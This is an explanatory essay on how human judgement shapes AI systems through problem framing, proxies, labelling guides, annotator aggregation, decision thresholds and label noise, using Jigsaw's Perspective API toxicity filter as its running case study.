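# Human judgement in the design and labelling of AI systems, and the failures it causes after deployment

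## Where human judgement enters an AI system

Most AI systems now in use rely on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. When the task is to classify things, each example usually has a *label*, the answer the system should learn to give. The labels come from *annotators*, mostly people but increasingly other AI models. The *ground truth* is the set of labels that developers treat as correct for training and testing. Chatbots learn first from unlabelled text and later from ratings of their answers, so they depend on annotators too.

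Someone has to decide what an AI system should predict, which examples to collect, which answers to allow and how well the system must perform. Many of these decisions are *judgement calls*, on which competent people could reasonably differ. A mistake is an error that the same people would all correct once they saw it. When a system does harm in use, a mistake can be corrected, but changing a judgement call means reconsidering a decision that may still look sound.

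### One filter, from idea to use

Perspective API is a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help websites deal with abusive comments. It scores a piece of text between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw plans to end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The service's history is unusually well documented. It grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation that had earlier produced a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes that classifier step by step.

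The first human judgement behind Perspective was the choice of problem. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, traced the system to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. The staff concluded that harassment drives people out of conversations and that human moderators cannot read everything. Software that scores comments is one response to those problems. Jigsaw also built another, a browser extension that leaves every comment in place and lets each reader choose how much toxicity to see. Scoring comments one at a time also means treating abuse as a property of the text, regardless of who wrote it or who was meant to read it.

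The designers care about toxicity, a *construct* that nobody can observe directly. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is disrespectful, rude or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The developers asked annotators to rate comments, rather than counting how many people left, and used the ratings as the *proxy*, the measurable stand-in for the construct. Hartmann and colleagues doubt the premise that toxic comments drive people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media, so the same material may drive some readers away and keep others engaged.

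Wulczyn and colleagues started with 63 million Wikipedia comments from 2004 to 2015. In a random sample of 37,611, only 0.9% were attacks, too few to learn from, so they added 78,126 comments by users blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The addition is easy to defend, but it meant that about 97% of the attacks in the labelled data came from users Wikipedia had already blocked. Any kind of abuse that administrators tended to overlook would be scarce in the data.

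Choosing the categories was a separate decision. Annotators could mark an attack as aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, of some other kind, or merely quoted. Wulczyn and colleagues collected these answers but used only two categories, attack and no attack. A comment that quotes an insult to complain about it can therefore end up in the same category as the insult itself. The New York Times, which gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments, had sorted them differently, with tags for incoherent and insubstantial comments as well as for attacks. According to Rieder and Skop, its former community editor Bassey Etim recalled that the tags would probably have been finer if the moderators had known how they would later be used.

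The labelling guide sets out how annotators should apply the categories, and a single word in it can change which comments fit. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to make people leave. The instructions to annotators covered comments that were rude "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so either was enough, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Both definitions are reasonable, but publishing one and training on the other is harder to defend and looks like a mistake. A guide can also be broader. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) counts sarcasm, condescension and accusations of ignorance as personal attacks. Under that guide, "Perhaps read the article before commenting" would probably count as a personal attack, though it might well be acceptable on Wikipedia.

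Wulczyn and colleagues hired their annotators through Crowdflower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each annotator had to pass a ten-question test, and anyone who fell below 70% accuracy had to leave, which removed about the worst 2%. Because the researchers had written the test, it could screen out people who saw abuse very differently from them, as well as careless workers. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared African American and LGBTQ raters as separate pools, and Jigsaw summarises the research as showing that rater identity had a statistically significant effect on identity-related labels.

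At least ten people labelled each Wikipedia comment, and somebody had to decide how to combine their answers, a step called *aggregation*. If seven of ten saw an attack, a majority vote records "attack", while the alternative records the split, 0.7 against 0.3. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both. In their best model, training on the split instead of the majority vote raised the correlation between the system's scores and the share of annotators who saw an attack from 58.8 to 68.2 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). It even predicted the majority's view slightly better. The choice also changes what a score of 0.7 means. A system trained on splits is estimating that 70% of annotators would call the comment an attack, whereas one trained on majority votes is estimating a 70% chance that most of them would.

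During training, the system adjusts itself to make one number, the *objective*, as small as possible. Here the objective was cross-entropy:

H(y, ŷ) = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

where y is the labelled share of each category and ŷ the system's prediction. The penalty grows as the system puts less probability on the labelled answer. In this plain form a missed death threat costs as much as a missed jibe, and a harmless comment wrongly flagged costs as much as an attack wrongly passed. Developers can add weights to change that. Leaving them out is also a decision about which errors matter, even if it comes as the default.

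A score has no effect until someone picks a *decision threshold*, the score above which the system acts. Wulczyn and colleagues balanced precision (the share of flagged comments that really are attacks) against recall (the share of attacks that get flagged), which suited their aim of counting attacks across Wikipedia. A newspaper that deletes comments automatically might prioritise precision, while a forum for teenagers might prioritise recall. Jigsaw let its users choose the threshold but advised against fully automated moderation. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers chose thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and often did not report them. Jigsaw had scaled the scores to a reference set that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections.

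Human judgement enters last in the test before release. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures of whether a model scores comments differently when they mention a particular group. One measure pairs harmless comments that mention, say, gay people with abusive comments that do not, and computes how often the model gives the abusive comment the higher score. A low figure suggests that the model is likely to flag harmless comments about the group. The measures do not depend on a single threshold, because the choice of threshold "can drastically change results". They do depend on trustworthy labels, and Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that labels are not always trustworthy. They tried to reduce this problem by using artificial sentences and many ratings per comment, but more ratings under the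 same labelling guide cannot reveal a problem in the guide. If the training and test labels both treat sarcasm as harmless, for example, the test will count a model as correct when it passes sarcastic comments.

Newer filters also depend on human judgement. "Guard models", language models that screen text against a written policy, can adopt a new definition without new labelling. Hartmann and colleagues observe that this moves the choice of definition to whoever writes the policy.

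### Three meanings of "subjective"

People call many of these steps subjective, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Sometimes they mean that perceptions or opinions differ, as when two annotators read the same comment and only one sees an attack. Researchers disagree about whether there is a single true label in such cases.

Human judgement sometimes means a technical choice that the designers could have made differently, such as how many annotators to hire or whether the model should read whole words or strings of letters. Such choices can remain in place after the reasons for them are gone. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers in the 1990s had so little capacity. Thousands of digit classifiers have since been trained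 on the smaller images and cannot read the originals.

Human judgement sometimes means a choice about values, especially about which errors are worse. For example, someone has to decide how many innocent comments a site may delete to catch one more threat.

Separating these three kinds of judgement is useful because people resolve each one differently. Asking more annotators, and a wider range of them, shows how opinions differ. Trying both options and comparing the results can often settle a technical choice. Somebody responsible for the site has to decide how many innocent comments it is acceptable to flag, because neither method can settle that. A single step can involve more than one of the three. Majority voting, for example, is a convenient way to get one label per comment, but if three annotators in ten disagree, it discards their view.

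### Where labels go wrong

Labelling has the largest research literature of these steps, and *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives the fullest overview of it. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026, and found that few described the decisions teams make during annotation. So in November and December 2025 they interviewed ten researchers based in North America who had worked as annotators, nine of whom had also managed annotation projects. Ten interviews are too few to show how common a practice is, and the paper does not use them that way, but they reveal decisions that published papers leave out. One interviewee, who wanted crowd workers to rate the clarity of websites' terms of service, had to decide whether to strip out the page formatting first. The formatting code made the text hard to read,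 but removing it also removed the bold type and font sizes, which affect how clear such a document is.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble, based on the literature and the interviews. The examples of ambiguity and impossibility in the table below come from applying their definitions to the comment filter, and the other three examples are theirs.

| Source | What has gone wrong | Example | Remedies they suggest |
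|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Judging the mood of a text by spotting keywords instead of reading it | Retrain annotators, give feedback, or filter them |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | A guide that is silent on whether a quoted insult counts | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The data do not settle the answer | A remark that only makes sense within a thread the annotator cannot see | Reprocess the data or drop the item |
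| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions | Judging a person's skin tone from a photograph | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Annotator identity | The wrong kind of annotator gave the answer, whatever the answer was | An AI model supplying ratings meant to capture human preferences | Filter annotators |

Of the five, only error is plainly a mistake by the person labelling, but all five can look alike in a spreadsheet, as labels that differ from what the team wanted. Confusing them can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers took low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the instructions were unclear or the items undecidable, and replacing the workers would not have solved either problem.

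### Agreement and correctness

Annotation is a kind of measurement, so it can be judged on its *reliability* (whether it gives the same result when repeated) and its *validity* (whether it measures the construct it is meant to measure). Annotation teams mostly check one form of reliability, the *agreement* between annotators who label the same item.

Even that number needs care. In a small check reported in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, two annotators agreed on 96 comments out of 100, which sounds close to perfect. But when most comments are harmless, two people who mark nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

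κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate to expect by chance. The reported kappa was 0.69, which implies a pₑ of about 0.87. Two people who each flagged seven comments, five of them the same, would produce exactly these figures. They would then have disagreed on four of the nine comments that either of them considered an attack. For the ten-person Wikipedia labels, Wulczyn and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They got 0.45 and noted that this was in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour.

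High agreement between annotators would not have shown that the labels were right. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement, which selected for reliability. If they had asked whether a comment contains a swear word, agreement would have been higher, but the labels would have been a poor measure of abuse, since friends swear at each other and a cruel remark can be polite.

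Teams sometimes knowingly give up detail in their labels to raise agreement between annotators. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had marked trial transcripts for passages that stereotyped women. Her team could not agree whether to code an interrupted exchange once or three times, so they labelled larger units of text, partly because that would raise agreement. A sexual remark repeated three times then counted once, although she said that repetition affects the people who hear it. Several interviewees knew that agreement does not show that labels are correct, but they aimed for it anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

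An easy extra check is to give annotators the same item again later. Someone who contradicts their earlier answer was perhaps tired or guessing, while someone who repeats a minority answer probably believes it. Hardly anyone does this; Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such a test reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research.

### Data in place of a specification

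In ordinary software engineering, engineers write a *specification*, which people can refer to when they disagree about what a program should do. Engineers can then check that the program matches the specification (verification) and that the specification captures what people wanted (validation). Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, point out that machine learning largely does without such a document. The system's behaviour follows from the data set and training objective that developers choose, which act as an implicit specification. They ask what developers can then verify the system against.

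They propose examining the choices behind the data as part of the design. This means asking how the team defined the categories, what it did with missing values, who produced the labels, and when the data will be out of date. They add that someone also has to choose how accurate a system must be to count as fit for use. In the comment filter, the decision about quoted insults may exist only as a pattern across more than 100,000 labelled comments, with no written statement that a reviewer could object to.

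A data set can also lose all record of which labels were judgement calls. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), which researchers have long used to test classifiers, describes 8,124 hypothetical specimens from 23 species. They were drawn from a field guide that sorted species into definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and of unknown edibility and not recommended. Whoever prepared the data merged the unknown species with the poisonous ones. This is sensible for people deciding what to eat, but it leaves an unknown number of labels unfounded for a researcher studying which features go with poison. The documentation still mentions the merger, but each row is labelled only "edible" or "poisonous", and Högberg and colleagues report that nobody preserved which specimens were the doubtful ones. A classifier with a perfect score on this data has learned to predict both which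 mushrooms are known to be poisonous and which were labelled poisonous as a precaution, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

Högberg and colleagues give a second case, in which changing the categories directly changed the score. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. When they regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types and trained again, accuracy rose to 92%. The second model is better only if the people choosing a rover's landing site don't need the distinctions it lacks.

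### When a judgement is to blame

A judgement call is to blame for a failure only if the designers had a defensible alternative, given what they could have known at the time, and choosing it would have changed the system's behaviour in a way that avoided the harm. Finding a human choice behind the failure is not enough, because every failure has one.

The mushroom data meet the first condition, since the compiler could have kept three categories or left out the doubtful species. They probably meet the second too. But the specimens are hypothetical and the data set is a benchmark, so there is no harm to attribute to the choice.

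Early versions of Jigsaw's Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Words for often-attacked groups appeared disproportionately in abusive comments, so the model came to associate the words themselves with abuse. Jigsaw later added Wikipedia articles containing such words as examples of harmless text, and Rieder and Skop report that this worked well for the words Jigsaw had selected. Whether the original data were to blame for a harm depends on how the website used the score. If software hid the comment unread, different training data could have kept it visible, but if a moderator read the flagged comment and published it, the bad score only wasted a little time.

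Design documents can often show that an alternative was available. They rarely show that it would have changed the system's behaviour, because other parts of the data may lead a model to behave the same way even under a different labelling guide. Testing this requires retraining the system with the alternative, or rerunning it with another threshold, and comparing the results.

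## Why some judgements average out and others are learned

Retraining a system on different labels is expensive, but a team can often predict the result with simple mathematics. The prediction depends mainly on whether annotators depart from the intended answer independently or all in the same way. Independent departures mostly cancel out in a large data set, but the system learns the ones that every annotator shares, however many labels the team collects. Both mistakes and judgement calls can be independent or shared. For example, tired annotators make scattered mistakes, while annotators who misread the same sentence in the labelling guide all make the same mistake.

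### Random flips

Take a group of comments that look alike to a comment filter. Let h be the share that really are attacks, and suppose each label flips to the opposite answer with probability r, whatever the comment. "Attack" labels then have two origins. Real attacks that keep their label contribute h(1 − r), and harmless comments whose label flips contribute (1 − h)r. The chance of an "attack" label is therefore

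h(1 − r) + (1 − h)r = h + r(1 − 2h)

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the best yes/no classifier outputs "attack" whenever the chance of an attack is above one half. Subtracting one half from the formula gives (1 − 2r)(h − ½), which has the same sign as h − ½ as long as r is below one half. Random flips then move every probability towards one half but never across it, so the best classifier does not change.

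| True chance of an attack (h) | Chance of an "attack" label, r = 0.2 | Chance of an "attack" label, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Comparisons between classifiers also remain valid under this noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out a result by Angluin and Laird, who introduced this model of noise in 1988: if labels are flipped at rate r, a classifier with a true error rate of e disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of r + e(1 − 2r). When 20% of labels are flipped, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of them, one that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23%, and one that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. All three look much worse than they are, but their ranking is still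 correct.

Learning from noisy labels takes more data. In the guarantee that Diochnos proves, the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2r)², where r is the fraction of labels that flip. Compared with no noise, that means 2.8 times as many examples at r = 0.2, 25 times as many at r = 0.4 and 100 times as many at r = 0.45. Suppose a team is choosing from a million candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect, and wants to be 95% sure that its choice has a true error below 5%. By this formula, about 14,000 examples are enough when there is almost no noise, 39,000 when a fifth of the labels flip, and 350,000 when two fifths do.

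Random labelling errors don't always average out, even with unlimited data. Long and Servedio proved this in 2010 for linear models, which add up weighted features of the input. On some data sets, any amount of random label flipping can leave a linear model trained with the usual objectives no better than guessing. These data sets are worst cases built for the proof. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) starts from this proof and shows that a model flexible enough to fit any pattern avoids the problem, and that a different training objective protects linear models too.

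Real annotators also find some comments harder than others, so the flip rate varies. If it stays below one half for every comment, the algebra above applies to each comment separately and the best yes/no classifier is still the same. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves this in more general form. The order of the scores, however, can change. A comment with a 90% chance of being an attack, whose labels flip 40% of the time, is labelled an attack 58% of the time. One with a 70% chance and a 5% flip rate is labelled an attack 68% of the time. A filter trained on these labels would rank the first comment lower, even though it is more likely to be an attack. The order is preserved only under further conditions on how the flip rate varies.

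Label errors no longer average out once the flip rate passes one half. If annotators miss 60% of the attacks written in slang they do not know, even a definite attack of that kind gets an "attack" label only 40% of the time, and the best classifier for those labels will pass it as harmless. Diochnos points out that this can happen when an earlier model supplies the labels, since that model may be wrong most of the time on one part of the data.

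### A rule that everyone follows

Suppose two teams write labelling guides for the same 10,000 comments. The strict guide counts condescension as an attack and the lenient one does not. Both are defensible, and 1,000 of the comments are attacks only under the strict guide. Annotators who follow the strict guide will mark all 1,000 as attacks. Measured against the lenient guide, their flip rate is 100% for those comments and zero for the rest. A flexible model with enough data learns the strict definition exactly. It scores 100% on test labels made under the strict guide, but it is wrong about 1,000 comments under the lenient one.

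Random flips in 10% of the lenient labels would also produce about 1,000 labels that contradict the lenient guide, but a good model learns to ignore them and gets all 10,000 comments right. It would still score only about 90% on a test set with the same noise. A model trained on the strict labels would get full marks on a test set labelled the same way, despite breaking the lenient guide 1,000 times. More data helps a model ignore random flips, but it also helps a model learn exactly where the strict guide's line falls.

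Neither guide contains a mistake. If the people running the site want condescending comments removed, the model's 100% score is correct. But if they expect the lenient rule, a test built from the strict guide won't show that the model follows a different one. A mistake in a guide has the same effect, because every annotator who followed the "or" in Jigsaw's instructions would have applied a wider definition than the one Jigsaw published.

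If annotators are split between the two guides, a yes/no classifier learns the guide that most of them follow. If 60% of annotators follow the strict guide, the 1,000 comments that only that guide counts as attacks get "attack" labels 60% of the time, and the classifier labels all 1,000 as attacks. If the share fell to 45%, perhaps because the team had hired through a different platform, the classifier would label none of them as attacks.

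### Majority voting

Majority voting works very well when the question has a right answer and annotators err independently. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

The same arithmetic has a different effect when annotators are reporting how a comment strikes them. Suppose 40% of a site's users find a comment harmful. A single annotator drawn at random from those users will call it harmful 40% of the time. A panel of five will do so when at least three of its members do:

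10(0.4³)(0.6²) + 5(0.4⁴)(0.6) + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

With 101 annotators the figure falls to about 2%. Paying for more annotators makes the label more repeatable, but the resulting label is "harmless" for a comment that two in five users find harmful.

The effect is stronger when a view belongs to a small group. If only a tenth of annotators would recognise a certain phrase as a slur, 59% of randomly chosen five-person panels will include none of them, and fewer than 1% will include the three needed for a majority. These figures assume random recruitment, which is generous. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that workers on crowdsourcing platforms do not mirror the population, and that projects often set no limit on how many items one person may label, so a few workers can supply much of the data.

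A model trained on majority labels reproduces the majority's view, and a poorly chosen test can hide this. Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, trained a simple classifier on majority labels for the Wikipedia comments. It was least accurate at predicting the opinions of the annotators who disagreed with the majority most often. They note that the classifier would have seemed equally good for everyone if the test had included only annotators who usually side with the majority.

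### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for weighting annotators without knowing any of the right answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens describe it as the foundation for many later models. The method assumes that every item has one true class. Each annotator has a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each answer for each true class. The method also assumes, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states, that annotators' behaviour stays constant and that, given an item's true class, annotators make their errors independently of one another.

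If the error rates were known, the probability of each class would follow from multiplication:

P(class | answers) ∝ P(class) × P(answer 1 | class) × P(answer 2 | class) × …

Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time about attacks and harmless comments alike, while Bob and Carl are right 60% of the time. Half of all comments are attacks. Ann marks a comment as an attack, and Bob and Carl mark it as harmless. The product for "attack" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and for "harmless" it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the comment is an attack is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, even though most of them marked it as harmless.

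Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the algorithm alternates between estimating them and estimating the true classes. It can start from the majority vote and calculate how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each class, and uses the new probabilities to re-estimate the rates. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

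When the assumptions hold, Dawid-Skene can be much more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve artificial annotators who missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Two were adversarial, answering worse than chance. With three labels per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. The advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points in a version without the adversarial annotators, where errors did not depend on the class.

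A shared misreading breaks the assumption of independent errors. Suppose ten annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 80%, all mark a quoted insult as an attack. Each answer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so even odds become about a million to one that the comment is an attack. But if all ten misread the guide as covering quotations, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's reading of the guide. An eleventh annotator who read it correctly will keep disagreeing with the others on such comments. Because the algorithm uses only the annotators' answers, it will assign that person a high error rate and little weight.

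AI annotators can have the same problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a case with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data and their prompt templates, and so tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes the judges' errors are independent gives the opposite label from the correct calculation, even when it uses the correct accuracy for each judge.

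The assumption of one true class fails in a different way. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by many people. The model attributed legitimate disagreement to annotator incompetence and shifted its estimates towards "unsafe". Fleisig and colleagues trace this kind of error to two meanings of the word "bias". An annotator whose answers lie far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced, and someone from the community under discussion may understand a comment better than the rest of the panel.

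### What each error costs

The result about random flips assumed that both kinds of error cost the same, which they rarely do. Let p be the probability that a comment is an attack, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Removing the comment costs (1 − p)F on average, and leaving it up costs pM. Removal is the cheaper option when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, a site should remove a comment when the probability that it is an attack is above 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. For a comment with a 30% chance of being an attack, removal does 0.7 units of harm on average, where one unit is the harm of a false alarm. Leaving it up does 0.3 units for a site that considers the errors equally bad, and 2.7 for one that considers a miss nine times as bad. So the first site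 should keep the comment and the second should remove it, even though they agree on how likely it is to be an attack. A newspaper that considers a wrongful deletion nine times as bad as a missed attack should remove a comment only when the probability is above 0.9. The labels can't show which of these sites has the right priorities.

Random label noise also does harm when one kind of error is worse than the other. With 20% flips, every probability the model learns lies between 0.2 and 0.8, as the table above shows. A site that removes comments at a threshold of 0.1 would then remove every comment, even those that are certainly harmless. It would have to raise its threshold to 0.26, which is what the model learns for a comment whose true chance of being harmful is 0.1. Even with 5% flips, a site that kept its threshold at 0.1 would still remove comments whose true chance of being harmful is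 only 5.6%.

Correcting the threshold requires knowing the noise rate r. Diochnos shows how to estimate it when the clean labels follow a rule that the model can learn. The best classifier then disagrees with the noisy labels at exactly the rate r, so its error rate on those labels gives an estimate of r. But if some of the disagreement comes from real differences of opinion among labellers, this method treats the minority's opinion as noise and corrects for it.

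The size of the labelling panel can matter as much as the threshold, though whoever chose it probably treated it as a budget question. A site that wants to act on any comment at least 10% of users find harmful should act on the earlier example, which 40% find harmful. If each training label is the majority vote of a five-person panel, the model learns a probability of about 0.32 for such comments, and the site removes them. With panels of 101, it learns about 0.02, and the site leaves them up.

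The rule also works only if p is a real probability on the site in question. Suppose a Perspective score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance that a comment was toxic in Jigsaw's reference set, where half the comments are toxic. Those are odds of nine to one. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise look like those in the reference set, the odds become 9 × 1/99, or a probability of about 8%. This is too low for a site that acts at 0.1.

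### Proxies and the limits of more data

A proxy can differ from its construct in a way that no amount of data will correct. For a case x, let t(x) be the quantity the designers care about, y(x) the average value of the proxy, and f(x) the model's prediction. The total error splits into two parts:

f(x) − t(x) = [f(x) − y(x)] + [y(x) − t(x)]

The first bracket is the error in predicting the proxy, which shrinks as the data set grows if the model is flexible enough. The second bracket is the gap between the proxy and the construct. It does not depend on the model or the size of the data set, so adding more examples does not reduce it.

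For instance, a forum might use reports from readers as its proxy for harm. Suppose half the posts of a certain kind are harmful in both English and Welsh, but readers report 60% of the harmful posts in English and only 20% in Welsh, because fewer people can read Welsh. Nobody reports harmless posts. The share of posts with a report is then 30% in English and 10% in Welsh. With 1,000 posts in each language, a model's estimates of these shares would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points for English and 1 for Welsh. With 100,000 posts in each, the errors would be about a tenth as large, but the gap of 20 points between two equally harmful groups would remain. The extra data would make the forum more confident that its Welsh posts are safer, and a test that uses reports as the ground truth would support that false conclusion.

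If readers reported 60% of harmful posts in both languages, the proxy would understate harm everywhere but still rank posts correctly, and the forum could lower its threshold to compensate. The ranking goes wrong when the gap between reports and actual harm varies with something the model can detect, such as language. Medical cost is a misleading proxy for medical need in the same way if some patients get less care than others for the same illness.

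Even a physical measurement can have this problem. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars in which a crater counted as fresh only if one image showed the place without it and a later image showed it there. A new crater in a place no spacecraft had photographed before was therefore labelled "not fresh", however recent it looked. A model trained on the catalogue could learn where the cameras had been pointing as well as what new craters look like.

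Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that more data, or data of more kinds, would solve such problems. They accept that this may improve a model's performance across settings, but answer that the data would still reflect somebody's choices. They are right about more data of the same kind, but data of another kind can at least measure the gap. If the forum paid bilingual moderators to read 500 posts in each language, it would soon find that its reports missed more harm in Welsh. The moderators' judgement would then become the standard, but it would not depend on how many readers each language has.

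### One truth or several

How to interpret disagreement between annotators depends on what the label should measure, which none of this settles. If there is a fact about whether a comment is an attack, annotators who disagree cannot all be right, and clearer rules should reduce their disagreement. But if the label is meant to record how people react to the comment, it should include their disagreement.

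The case for a single answer is strongest when somebody has to apply a policy consistently. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this *prescriptive* labelling. The guide states one belief about what counts as, say, hate speech, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. When two annotators disagree, either one has misapplied the guide or the guide has a gap, and the team can find out which and fix it. Outsiders can also read a written guide and object to it. In a small experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators agreed far more when using detailed guidelines than when using a short definition. This shows that people can follow a rule they did not choose, but it is not evidence that the rule is good.

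Others see disagreement as information. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises how this view developed in language technology. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that collecting more ratings did not resolve disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another, and that noise alone could not explain it. That matters because the task looks much more objective than judging toxicity. Plank proposed the neutral term "human label variation" and argued that it affects data collection, training and evaluation. Basile and colleagues argued against testing models on a single correct answer when people disagree about it. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile named the approach *perspectivism* and called for methods that preserve annotators' differing views.

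In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case against treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose differences need cleaning up. They call this a fallacy and describe majority voting as a main way in which data sets discriminate against minorities. They add that workers who fear losing their pay may suppress their own views and guess what the client wants, so high agreement may partly reflect how well they guess.

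Munir and colleagues grouped the papers by theme and did not pool their measurements. Their review is good evidence that these criticisms recur across many kinds of task, but it cannot show how often majority voting changes a system's decisions or how much harm results. The worry about guessing is also not a reason to prefer perspectivism in particular, since a worker who hides their opinion spoils a survey of opinions at least as badly as a set of labels made by following a rule.

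Högberg and colleagues extend the argument to experts. Radiologists disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier reading of the same image. This evidence does not fit how people tend to treat expert annotators, either as oracles who always know the answer or as sensors who record it neutrally. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the resulting models. They reply to the objection that this is too much work by saying that the work is necessary if people are to know where a model can be relied on.

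Experts can disagree even when a question has a correct answer. If two radiologists differ over whether a growth is malignant, one of them is wrong, and a biopsy can often show which. But two readers who differ over whether a joke is insulting may both be right about how it strikes them, and no test would prove either wrong. Dawid and Skene's assumption that each item has a single true class therefore fits the growth but not the joke. Much of the dispute comes from applying conclusions about one kind of case to the other.

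Röttger and colleagues propose dealing with both by choosing explicitly between prescriptive labelling and *descriptive* labelling, which asks annotators for their own view and treats the results as a survey. They consider neither approach better in general. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, and a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. They object to making no choice, which in their view was the usual practice, because the labels then neither represent a range of opinion nor apply one rule consistently.

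A prescriptive guide cannot anticipate every comment, so annotators still use their own judgement where it has gaps, and someone has to decide whose belief goes into it. Descriptive labelling needs far more people. If 40% of users find a comment harmful, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 92 randomly chosen annotators. With five annotators, the margin of error is more than 40 points. Röttger and colleagues mention a study by Sap and colleagues that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

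Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism but find several problems in it. One is that its supporters seldom say how much disagreement is acceptable. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". For hate speech, people disagree about where the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable labels lies. If nobody states it, the annotators who happen to take part will set it, which is what perspectivists object to in majority voting. Fleisig and colleagues ask researchers to state the boundary before labelling starts, along with whose views should count. For a medical question that might be only doctors, and for a community's rules it might be every member.

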